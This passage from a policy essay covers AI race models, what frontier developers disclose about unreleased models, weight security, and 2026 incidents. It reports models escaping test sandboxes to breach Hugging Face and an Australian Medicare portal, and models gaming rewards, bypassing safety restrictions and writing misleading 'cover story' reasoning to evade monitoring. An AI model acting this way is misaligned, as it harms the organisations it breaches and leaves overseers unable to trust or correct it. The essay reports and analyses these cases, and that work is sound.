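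But B could then cheat by secretly lowering its safety level to just under 0.7. It would narrowly win and expect a payoff of nearly 0.7, which is better than 0.5. So A has no reason to trust B's promise unless it can check what B is doing and respond in time.

The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) centres on how two firms check and respond to each other's AI development. Each firm continually chooses how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change its pace at any time after seeing what the other does. Meanwhile, society's ability to handle AI safely improves at a fixed, slower rate. If the more advanced firm goes beyond what is safe, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

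If the risk is low, the only stable outcome is that both firms race. If it is high, both keep to a safe pace out of self-interest, without any agreement or government intervention. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

Firms in this model may tolerate a lot of risk. Suppose full-speed development by both firms would raise their profits by 20% a year, and the safe pace is half as fast. In the simplest version, where the chance of disaster is constant once AI passes the safe level, both firms prefer racing together to holding back together unless that chance exceeds 10% a year. They accept this much risk because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to others would hold back more readily.

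Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens if a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model, so that it can race in secret while its rival keeps to the safe pace. If the safe pace is half of full speed, a six-month delay before deployment lets the racing firm build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. A one-month delay gives it a lead of only about two weeks. Because longer delays make cheating more tempting, openness about internal models makes restraint easier to sustain, which is the reverse of the 2013 result.

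In the 2013 model, a leader uses information about its rival to work out how much risk it must take to stay ahead, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm uses that information to detect when a rival stops cooperating. For most of the race, companies release AI systems every few months and respond to one another, which looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model. A final push to recursive self-improvement, with no later chance to respond, would look more like the 2013 model. Openness could therefore make the race safer for years and then more dangerous near the end.

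### What each kind of disclosure does

#### Capabilities

In these models, the effect of revealing capabilities depends mainly on how close the rivals turn out to be. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the Americans would think they were far behind and give up. But he never showed them the missiles, and the US Air Force, which privately believed it was behind, pressed for more of its own. When better intelligence arrived in 1961, the US had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the US had more than 1,000.

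The Soviet satellite Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival. The US had not been rushing to launch its own satellite, but did so four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the case of rivals who know they are far behind with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries agree not to build nuclear weapons.

These cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it, because there is only one for each combination of openness and distance, and each has other explanations. For instance, countries stay in the nuclear treaty partly because they fear sanctions and value their allies' protection.

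A rival that is far behind may not give up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. In that model, a trailing state that is weak or only moderately hostile holds back unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap makes the race more dangerous if the rivals are bitter enemies. A state that learned it was hopelessly behind might attack before its rival's lead grew.

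Disclosure may also leave rivals unsure where they stand. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its capability are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could read the same results and disagree about who was ahead. Companies also choose what to reveal. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists reasons economists have found for announcing progress, such as to show strength or to persuade cautious competitors to drop out. A competitor should therefore treat an impressive announcement partly as an attempt to influence it, and silence as a possible sign of either weakness or a hidden lead.

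Bostrom notes that openness about capabilities also helps governments and the public prepare, and lets a government see when it needs to step in. The race models leave out these benefits, so they don't show that secrecy is better overall, even where they predict that disclosure makes rivals more reckless.

#### Safety methods

Sharing safety methods is easier to defend. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that μ in the 2013 model reflects how hard the AI is to build compared with how hard it is to make safe. A developer that publishes a technique making safety half as hard to achieve for every team in effect doubles μ. With two teams and enmity of 1, raising μ from 2 to 4 cuts the average risk from 42% to 23% when capabilities are public, and from 33% to 8% when they are private.

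The developer gives up little by sharing safety techniques, since its rivals become safer without becoming more capable. Bostrom calls openness about these techniques "unambiguously good", provided that it doesn't reveal too much else. But a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, so sharing it can make rivals more capable. He adds that outsiders may be especially helpful with safety research. A company gets plenty of feedback on whether its AI works but much less on whether it is safe, so it can more easily fool itself about safety.

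#### Safety levels

The teams in the 2013 model never see each other's safety levels. If they could, A and B might each agree to be careful for as long as the other was. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop if, and only if, the others stop. But if firms can't reliably see who has stopped, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that another will give way first. Disclosing safety status could prevent this only if rivals could check it, since a reckless developer has an incentive to claim that it is careful.

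Customers can also punish a careless developer. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models teams that share a market in proportion to their speed, and assumes that a team that ignores safety may be found out and lose all its sales. If such a team is twice as fast as a careful rival, it would take two-thirds of the market, compared with half if it were careful too. Leaving aside the cost of precautions and the risk of disaster, ignoring safety is less profitable than being careful once the chance of being found out exceeds one in four.

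The same threat of losing customers gives a careless developer a strong reason to hide an accident that nobody else would discover. The threat works best as discipline when outsiders can find failures for themselves, or when a developer would lose more by hiding a failure than by admitting it.

### Testing the theory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simple race. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round.

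The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. A player's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either, but the opponent's previous choice did. Other things equal, the odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 times as high after the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, although this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

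The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should confirm them before anyone relies on them. Each player's risk also affected only that player, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. Still, the finding about opponents suggests that disclosing safety status could make rivals either more or less careful. A developer that sees a rival being careful may be careful too, but it may also skip a test if it learns that its rival has done so.

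The experiment did not test the 2013 result because it did not compare races with hidden positions to races with visible ones. Researchers could test it by hiding the score from half the pairs and making both players lose everything in a disaster.

If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, developers should become more secretive as the path to a powerful technology becomes clearer. Nuclear physicists followed this pattern. Around 1940, when estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. American scientists started to conceal their results as a bomb began to look achievable. To test the prediction on AI companies, researchers could compare what the companies published about their training methods in 2020 with what they publish now, though commercial competition would explain some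 of any decline.

Researchers could also measure how long a developer tests a model before release, and whether that period shrinks after a close competitor announces a stronger one. If Armstrong and colleagues are right, a leader should cut its testing most when the announcement shows that its rival is just behind. To test Fudenberg and Koh's model, researchers could compare developers whose internal models are visible to rivals with developers whose internal models are not. Both comparisons require the dates when companies finished training their models, began using them internally and completed their safety tests. For unreleased models, often only the developer knows those dates.

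## What US developers reveal and withhold about unreleased models

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. For seven months, its staff had a much better model than any the public knew about. Every developer has a gap like this because testing takes time, but in 2026 the gap also depends on whether a company intends to release its best model at all.

### How the gap opens

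A company can use a new model internally as soon as training ends. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had an internal "Model 2" that appeared stronger than Mythos 5, then its best model. Staff used both models "heavily" for coding, long autonomous tasks and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), and the company had no plans to release Model 2. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions it trains as part of its ordinary research. It said the improvement was noticeable but smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year.

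Anthropic was open about Model 2's existence, but it was less confident in its assessment of the model's dangers than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. A developer in that position can be completely candid and still tell outsiders little about how dangerous its model is.

Companies also release some models only to selected customers. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The Information reported that in June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners. The Trump administration had asked for the limit to make sure such powerful models had adequate safeguards, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)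 reported that in September OpenAI announced a broad release of its next model, Astra, but at first reserved the strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers. When a release is restricted, the public knows the model exists but can't test the company's claims about it.

Finally, a company may shelve a planned release because the tests go badly or a better model is nearly ready. If the company never announced the model, the public may never hear of it.

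Outsiders often learn about unreleased models when one does something remarkable. In September OpenAI revealed that a model more powerful than Astra had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). An Anthropic mathematician later used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. Unreleased models also carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. Each case shows only one thing that a model did, so outsiders still don't know how often these models succeed, what they cost to run or how much of their companies' work they do.

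Outsiders also know little about how companies decide to use a model internally. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that companies have become more open about public releases, but cites researchers who suspect that companies may largely lack formal procedures for internal use. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), existing rules touch on internal use without specifying what developers should tell the public. This matters for the race because companies use their internal models for AI research. A developer that stops releasing its best models may still be using them to build better ones, which would make its progress harder to see.

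### The Axios investigation

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios investigation published on 24 November 2026, draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Researchers have found the models difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders think they can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

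The sources said that models become better at cheating as they become more capable, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well. For example, a model may get round a safety restriction that prevents it from scoring higher. Developers have tried to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. But according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes leave out their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story". If that is right, developers are losing one of their main ways of noticing the cheating.

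One option under discussion is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell access only through products for business, science or mathematics. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports researchers' warning that internal testing and use also carry risks. Anthropic made the same point in its reply to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company added that it might slow down or hold models back even at a cost, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

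OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. It published them on 18 November, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). The requirements include cutting frontier training environments off from the internet and assessing risks at several stages of development. In their quoted replies, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denies having much stronger models in-house.

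Mills doesn't name her sources, say how many work at each company or identify most of the models they describe. The article includes no test results that quantify "far more powerful". Both companies employ thousands of people, and alarmed employees have more reason than others to speak to a reporter. The article is therefore good evidence that people close to these models are frightened of them, but weak evidence of how many are. Other outlets' versions rely on the same interviews, so they add no independent evidence.

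The companies' own publications support part of the article's account. Anthropic had disclosed Model 2, and two days before the article appeared, OpenAI published a chart that included an internal model well ahead of its released ones. There is much less public evidence for the claim that nobody can control the strongest models. Incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in show that control has sometimes failed, but they don't show that it can't be made to work.

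In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced models too dangerous for general release. Kutuzov (2026), in *Particularly dangerous*, asked whether they were trying to build public interest before selling shares. Frightening models may impress investors, but employees have said that their company's best product can never be sold, which would be an odd way to promote it. Several employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profit before safety.

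### OpenAI's perplexity figures

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, posted the company's chart on 22 November. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* discloses how well the company's base models, which have only been pretrained, predict text that was not in their training data. Developers usually treat such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times.

Log-perplexity, which engineers also call cross-entropy loss, measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token (word fragment) that might come next. Suppose it gives the correct token a probability of 90% at one point and 10% at the next. The natural logarithms of these probabilities, with the minus signs removed, are about 0.11 and 2.30. Their average, 1.20, is the model's log-perplexity on those two tokens. A model that gave the correct token a probability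 of 30% every time would get the same score.

Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. The measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the 30% in this example is below the simple average of 50%.

OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of their training data. The percentages below are converted from its scores in the same way, assuming it uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

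| Model | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Model used on open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing questions |

These small differences compound with each token. Over 100 tokens, a model that scores 0.76 assigns the correct text more than three million times the probability that a model scoring 0.91 does.

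Pachocki argues that this number tracks progress better than ordinary tests, which models soon master. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before the upgrade to 0.76, when groundbreaking results began arriving one after another in a single Slack thread. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure.

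#### What the disclosure cost

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but considered shared safety measures more urgent. OpenAI's scores fell steeply in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term research and computing investment and only partly to automation. A competitor deciding how to divide its chips between pretraining and reinforcement learning now has good evidence from these figures that pretraining still yields gains.

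Microsoft has already used the disclosure to compare its own model with OpenAI's. With OpenAI's permission, it ran MAI-2 Base on the same code and reported a score of 0.819, about level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft therefore knows that its model is about 0.06 behind the one that made the mathematical breakthroughs, which is three-quarters of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

A rival can't tell from the figures how OpenAI achieved them, and still has to work out the model's design, the training data and the many engineering choices that brought the score down. In terms of the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, OpenAI revealed its position. Knowing that position might lead a close rival to take more risks, but it doesn't make the rival more capable.

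OpenAI may have acted out of both public spirit and self-interest. Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggests that OpenAI also wanted to stay in the news and become the standard against which other companies are measured. A company that is ahead also gives up less by announcing its position than one that is behind, which would be revealing its weakness.

#### What the number misses

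Scores from different companies are hard to compare. Lambert notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that a developer can lower its model's perplexity just by changing the size of its vocabulary, the set of tokens its tokenizer cuts text into. Suppose one company's tokenizer cuts a file of code into 300 tokens, and its model averages 0.80 per token, for a total of 240. If another company's tokenizer cuts the same file into 250 tokens and its model predicts the whole file equally well, its total is also 240, but its average is 0.96. On OpenAI's scale, the second model would look barely better than GPT-3.5.

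Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests dividing by the file's length in bytes instead of its number of tokens, which would give both models the same score. Companies would still need to use the same test text, but OpenAI can't give its code to everyone, and a published test would soon end up in training data.

The tokenizer problem may affect OpenAI's own chart. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter, thezvi, that OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. A larger vocabulary usually produces fewer, longer tokens that are harder to predict, so without a correction the later models would look worse than they are. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the chart's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

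The measure also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model works through a problem step by step before answering, makes models far more capable without raising their scores. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, even though reasoning models had since transformed what AI could do. Someone tracking only this score from 2023 to late 2025 would have concluded that OpenAI had nearly stopped making progress.

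Google DeepMind researchers quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* say a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Averaging over thousands of ordinary tokens can hide a confident mistake on an important one.

Pachocki concedes much of this. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces his list of the metric's weaknesses, one of which is that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some text is impossible to predict, so no model can reach zero. As models approach the true minimum, a tiny improvement may correspond to a large gain in ability. The score seems most useful for tracking successive models from one company, but even then outsiders also need tests of what the finished models can do.

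### Why companies keep secrets

American developers used to be much more open. Researchers at Google, Meta and OpenAI published their breakthroughs for academics and competitors to read, but this ended as the companies turned to products after ChatGPT, according to NBC Los Angeles' *AI research takes a backseat to profits*. In April 2026, a columnist in Axios' *We've been warned* described the companies as growing less transparent while their models grew more powerful. Emery-Xu and colleagues would have predicted this, though by then the companies could also make much more money.

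#### Theft of weights

A model's weights are stored as a file. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who steals the file gets the finished model without paying for its training, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. They still need chips to run it, but far fewer than its developer needed to train it.

One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the building. A thief could copy that terabyte in about 17 minutes at a gigabyte a second, but would need more than 11 days at a megabyte a second, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025.

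The protection a company needs depends on who might try to steal its model weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, identified 38 ways of attacking a developer and defined five security levels. Each level should stop most attacks of the kind described beside it.

| Level | Attackers | Approximate scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
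| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies, on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

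If Chinese or American leaders believed that superintelligence would decide the balance of power, they would make stealing it a top-priority operation. RAND's researchers expected SL5 to take years more work and require help from national security agencies. Strong security also slows research because it limits who has access, tightens controls on software and isolates computers. A company that adopts it may fall behind competitors that don't, and the same is true of safety precautions.

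*America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, is more pessimistic. The Harrises claim that the leading American laboratories could not stop a determined state from obtaining their models. They say that attackers had already taken intellectual property from one company's AI data centre, and that an operation costing about $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for at least six months. They also warn that many data-centre components come from China, and that the strongest protections are hard to add once a building is finished.

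These claims rest largely on conversations with people the paper doesn't name. An outsider can't check the $20,000 figure without learning how to carry out the attack, which the paper understandably doesn't explain. The general point is easier to accept because RAND's researchers had reached a similar view of what it takes to stop a state attacker.

#### Theft of methods

Stolen methods can be nearly as valuable as stolen weights. On Genewein's estimate of how fast training algorithms improve, a rival who stole a year's worth of improvements could train the same model with a third to a sixth of the computing power. That would greatly help Chinese developers, who are short of advanced chips.

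Spies and hackers have already stolen secrets from US developers. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details about the design of its technology from a staff forum. OpenAI told its employees and board but not the public. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers for China's benefit. Neither case involved the theft of a frontier model's weights.

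#### Distillation

A rival that can buy access to a model can copy some of its abilities without breaking into the developer's systems. In February 2026 Anthropic said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Outsiders can't copy an unreleased model this way because they can't collect its answers.

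Fear of distillation can also lead developers to withhold safety information. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, citing competitive advantage as one reason. This kept valuable training material from rivals, but it also meant that independent researchers couldn't check the full text for misleading reasoning.

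#### Misuse and the law

Some information is dangerous whoever reads it, such as the details of a flaw that a model finds in widely used software. The developer should keep those details secret until the flaw is fixed. Axios reports that security officials and business leaders also worry that spies, criminals and rogue insiders could get hold of the models themselves. Restricted release reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Kutuzov cites a Bloomberg report that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos.

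Anthropic now has a legal reason to withhold figures about its models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanked OpenAI for its perplexity figures, which measure how well a model predicts the next token, and added, "More than Anthropic did!" But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic has just sold shares to the public and is in a legal quiet period until 14 December, so it may have to wait until then to publish its own. If it published them sooner, shareholders might ask in court why they were missing from the prospectus. The prospectus does list "existential risks to humanity" among the risks to investors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

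Most of these are reasons to protect a model's weights, methods or outputs. They are much weaker reasons for a company to hide that a powerful model exists, or that staff are struggling to control it.

### Should anyone build AGI in secret?

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Kokotajlo argues that a company that automates AI research will be tempted to keep its best systems to itself while it uses them to build their successors. The public might not learn about those systems until months later, when AI would be far more capable.

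He considers this unsafe because very few people would be looking for mistakes. The researchers with access would be rushing to stay ahead and would have reasons to believe their own methods worked. Thousands of outside scientists who might notice a flaw wouldn't know there was anything to examine. He considers it unethical because a few executives, perhaps with a few officials, would control the world's most powerful technology without the people it affected knowing. If they used it to gain political power, legislators and courts might find out too late to stop them.

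One objection to openness is that it helps rivals. In his 2016 paper, Bostrom warned that sharing scientific results and code could make the race closer, leaving the leader less time for safety. Aschenbrenner likewise wants the laboratories to lock down their secrets. The Trump administration also sees falling behind as the greater danger. "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the Chinese in September 2026, Axios reported.

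Kokotajlo can largely accept Bostrom's warning about code, because his proposals don't require developers to publish code, weights or anything else that would give a rival the means to build the model. In a 2024 article for Time, he and Dean Ball, who later helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, proposed that developers disclose what their unreleased models can do and what goals and principles they train them to follow. They also called for developers to publish their arguments that a model is safe, and for the law to protect employees who report dangers.

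Disclosure might still provoke a rival. If an American company announced that AI was now doing all its research, Beijing could respond by seizing chips for a national programme, spying more or cutting safety tests. Chinese developers would also learn that the goal was achievable, which may be all they need if Tencent's Yao Shunyu is right about them. This is a stronger objection to disclosure than the risk of stolen recipes, and better publication rules won't remove it.

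However, it assumes that the project would otherwise stay secret. A project with thousands of employees and enormous data centres is difficult to hide from a major intelligence service, and Mills found more than two dozen people willing to discuss unreleased models with a journalist. If Beijing discovered the project anyway, secrecy would mainly have kept it from the American public and from scientists who might have helped. Chinese officials might also assume the worst about a programme the United States had tried to hide. Keeping methods and weights secret can protect a lead for some time, but hiding the project's existence looks harder to justify.

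Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, goes further than Kokotajlo. Amodei had just proposed a legally required waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a developer could use a new model to help build a more capable one. Patel would require the developer to release the model to the public at least 90 days before using it to help build its successor. He thinks this would help developers improve alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended.

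The rule would let millions of users find problems that a few hundred testers had missed. It would also stop a company from declaring a model too dangerous to sell and then putting it in charge of AI research. But public release would let rivals distil each model before its developer could use it to build the next, and could let criminals misuse it. Developers the law doesn't cover wouldn't have to wait. Regulators could avoid some of these drawbacks by giving independent researchers access during the waiting period instead, though researchers would find fewer problems than the public would.

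### What companies can publish without helping rivals

The table shows what a rival could build with each of the main kinds of information about an unreleased model.

| Information | What a rival gains | Safe to publish? |
|---|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | Knowledge of how far behind it is | Yes |
| Results of safety tests, and incidents | Warnings about failures that it might also face | Yes, once any security hole is fixed |
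| What staff use the model for | An idea of how fast the developer is moving | Yes |
| Dates of training, testing and first internal use | An idea of the developer's schedule | Yes, if necessary after a delay |
| Safety methods | Safer models, and sometimes more useful ones | Usually |
| Pretraining scores such as log-perplexity | Its position, and evidence about where to spend its chips | Usually |
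| Full records of the model's reasoning | Material for distillation | Only in small samples |
| Training methods and data preparation | The ability to build a similar model with fewer chips | No |
| Weights | The model itself | No |

Items near the top can reveal more than necessary. An account of an accident during training might describe the tasks the developer trains its models on, which competitors would want to know. The developer can usually leave out those details and still explain what the model did, which safeguard failed and how long staff took to notice.

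Developers should publish test results in more detail. A score means little unless the company says how many attempts the model had, how much computing power it used and whether testers had turned off its safeguards. These details would help a rival estimate how far behind it is, but wouldn't show it how to train the model.

Developers' internal use of unreleased models is probably the most neglected subject of disclosure. If a company disclosed what share of its AI research a model performs, how often people check that work and what the model may do without permission, outsiders could judge how close the company was to recursive self-improvement. A rival would learn that AI research can be automated, but would still have to build a model capable of doing it.

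A company can let a trusted outsider review what it can't publish. Anthropic did this with METR, and the public saw a redacted version of METR's report. Nathan Calvin, quoted in thezvi, suspects that the full version contains the equivalent of the perplexity scores OpenAI published, though he has no inside information.

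## How safety failures become public, and what the law requires

In 2026, AI models from four American developers got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. The models were being trained or tested, and their developers had not meant them to access those systems. Many of the dates are now public, so these incidents give a rough measure of how long developers take to notice a safety failure and then to tell anyone.

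### The incidents of 2026

In July OpenAI was testing how well its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) could attack computer systems. Hundreds of the agents left their isolated test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) later said that the most capable model involved was an internal research prototype it never intended to release.

OpenAI did not notice for about a week that its own AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face stopped the attack and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attackers had reached its data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own agents, and it said so publicly the next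 day.

A month earlier, OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model to research what the Australian government spends on skin medicines in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's statement, which says the company found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records. OpenAI also found that its models had been active on the websites of three other Australian agencies.

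The Anthropic, Google and Meta incidents happened in tests run by Irregular, an Israeli security firm. Anthropic's Claude models breached three organisations, starting in April. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, after Irregular accidentally left internet access open and gave a simulated target the name of a real company. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports that Google says Gemini stopped each time it recognised a real system, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after suspecting that it had reached one. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Meta says its model did not escape a secure test environment or carry out an advanced attack.

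| Incident | When it happened | Developer learned | Those affected learned | Public learned, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face detected the attack itself; OpenAI admitted responsibility about 21 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from Australia's prime minister |
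| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Between 21 and 30 July | Date unclear; two had not noticed | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Google, three companies | May | End of July | Date unclear | 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked |
| Meta | Date unclear | Late July | Date unclear | By 26 August, from Meta |

KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the prime minister dated the Medicare breach to 18 July (already 19 July in Australia). Documents later tabled in parliament put it in June.

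The public heard first from the developer in only two of these five cases. It learned of a sixth from a government tester, the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, as Anthropic recounts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). No such list can include failures that developers have kept secret, so the full record is probably worse.

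### Eighty-four days

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. OpenAI didn't know about the breach for up to 55 of those days. Its security team found it only after the Hugging Face attack, when it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs, and had recorded it internally by 12 August. OpenAI then took at least 29 more days to tell the government.

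When OpenAI did email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, it used an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the email about 36 hours after it arrived. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which reconstructs the affair from almost 100 pages of official messages, shows that the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email, and the public heard five days later.

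Some of that last delay was the government's choice. The agency's head of information security told a ministerial office that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The agency had taken the portal offline on 15 September, three days before he wrote, so secrecy was no longer needed to protect it from attack.

Early disclosures can also be wrong. OpenAI's first email said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. A developer that discloses early may have to correct itself, but waiting for certainty leaves the victim exposed. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI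 contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

### Does rivalry explain the delays?

A developer that fears its competitors has a reason to hide a failure. Google's conduct fits this best. Irregular told Google about the breaches at the end of July, and Google said nothing in public for about seven weeks. Google's explanation is that the hacks caused no harm, and it compared them to a "bug bounty", in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws in their systems. The comparison is poor because a company that offers a bounty has invited people to look. Google did notify the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

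However, Irregular told all the affected developers at about the same time. Anthropic made a public disclosure within days and Meta within about a month. Both face many of the same competitors as Google, so competition alone can't explain why Google was so much slower. Competition may even have encouraged Anthropic to disclose, since a company that markets itself as careful can gain from being candid.

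Using a contractor explains some of the delay before a developer knew of a breach, but not what the developer did afterwards. Failure to notice the breach explains more of the delay. Anthropic's earliest breach went undetected for about three months, and Anthropic found it only because OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted it to check its records, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*. Two of the three organisations had not noticed either. Anthropic then urged other laboratories to do similar reviews in its announcement, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

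Rivalry could still be why developers miss problems. In late May, an OpenAI team saw that models under test were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised a further alert on 27 June, but staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue (The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). After the attack, OpenAI tightened its controls, in its own words, "at the cost of research velocity", which is the trade-off between safety and speed that the race models assume. Nothing OpenAI has published establishes whether staff let the test continue because they were in a hurry.

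California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, blaming the attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has yet tested this allegation, but a trial could make public internal messages that would test it.

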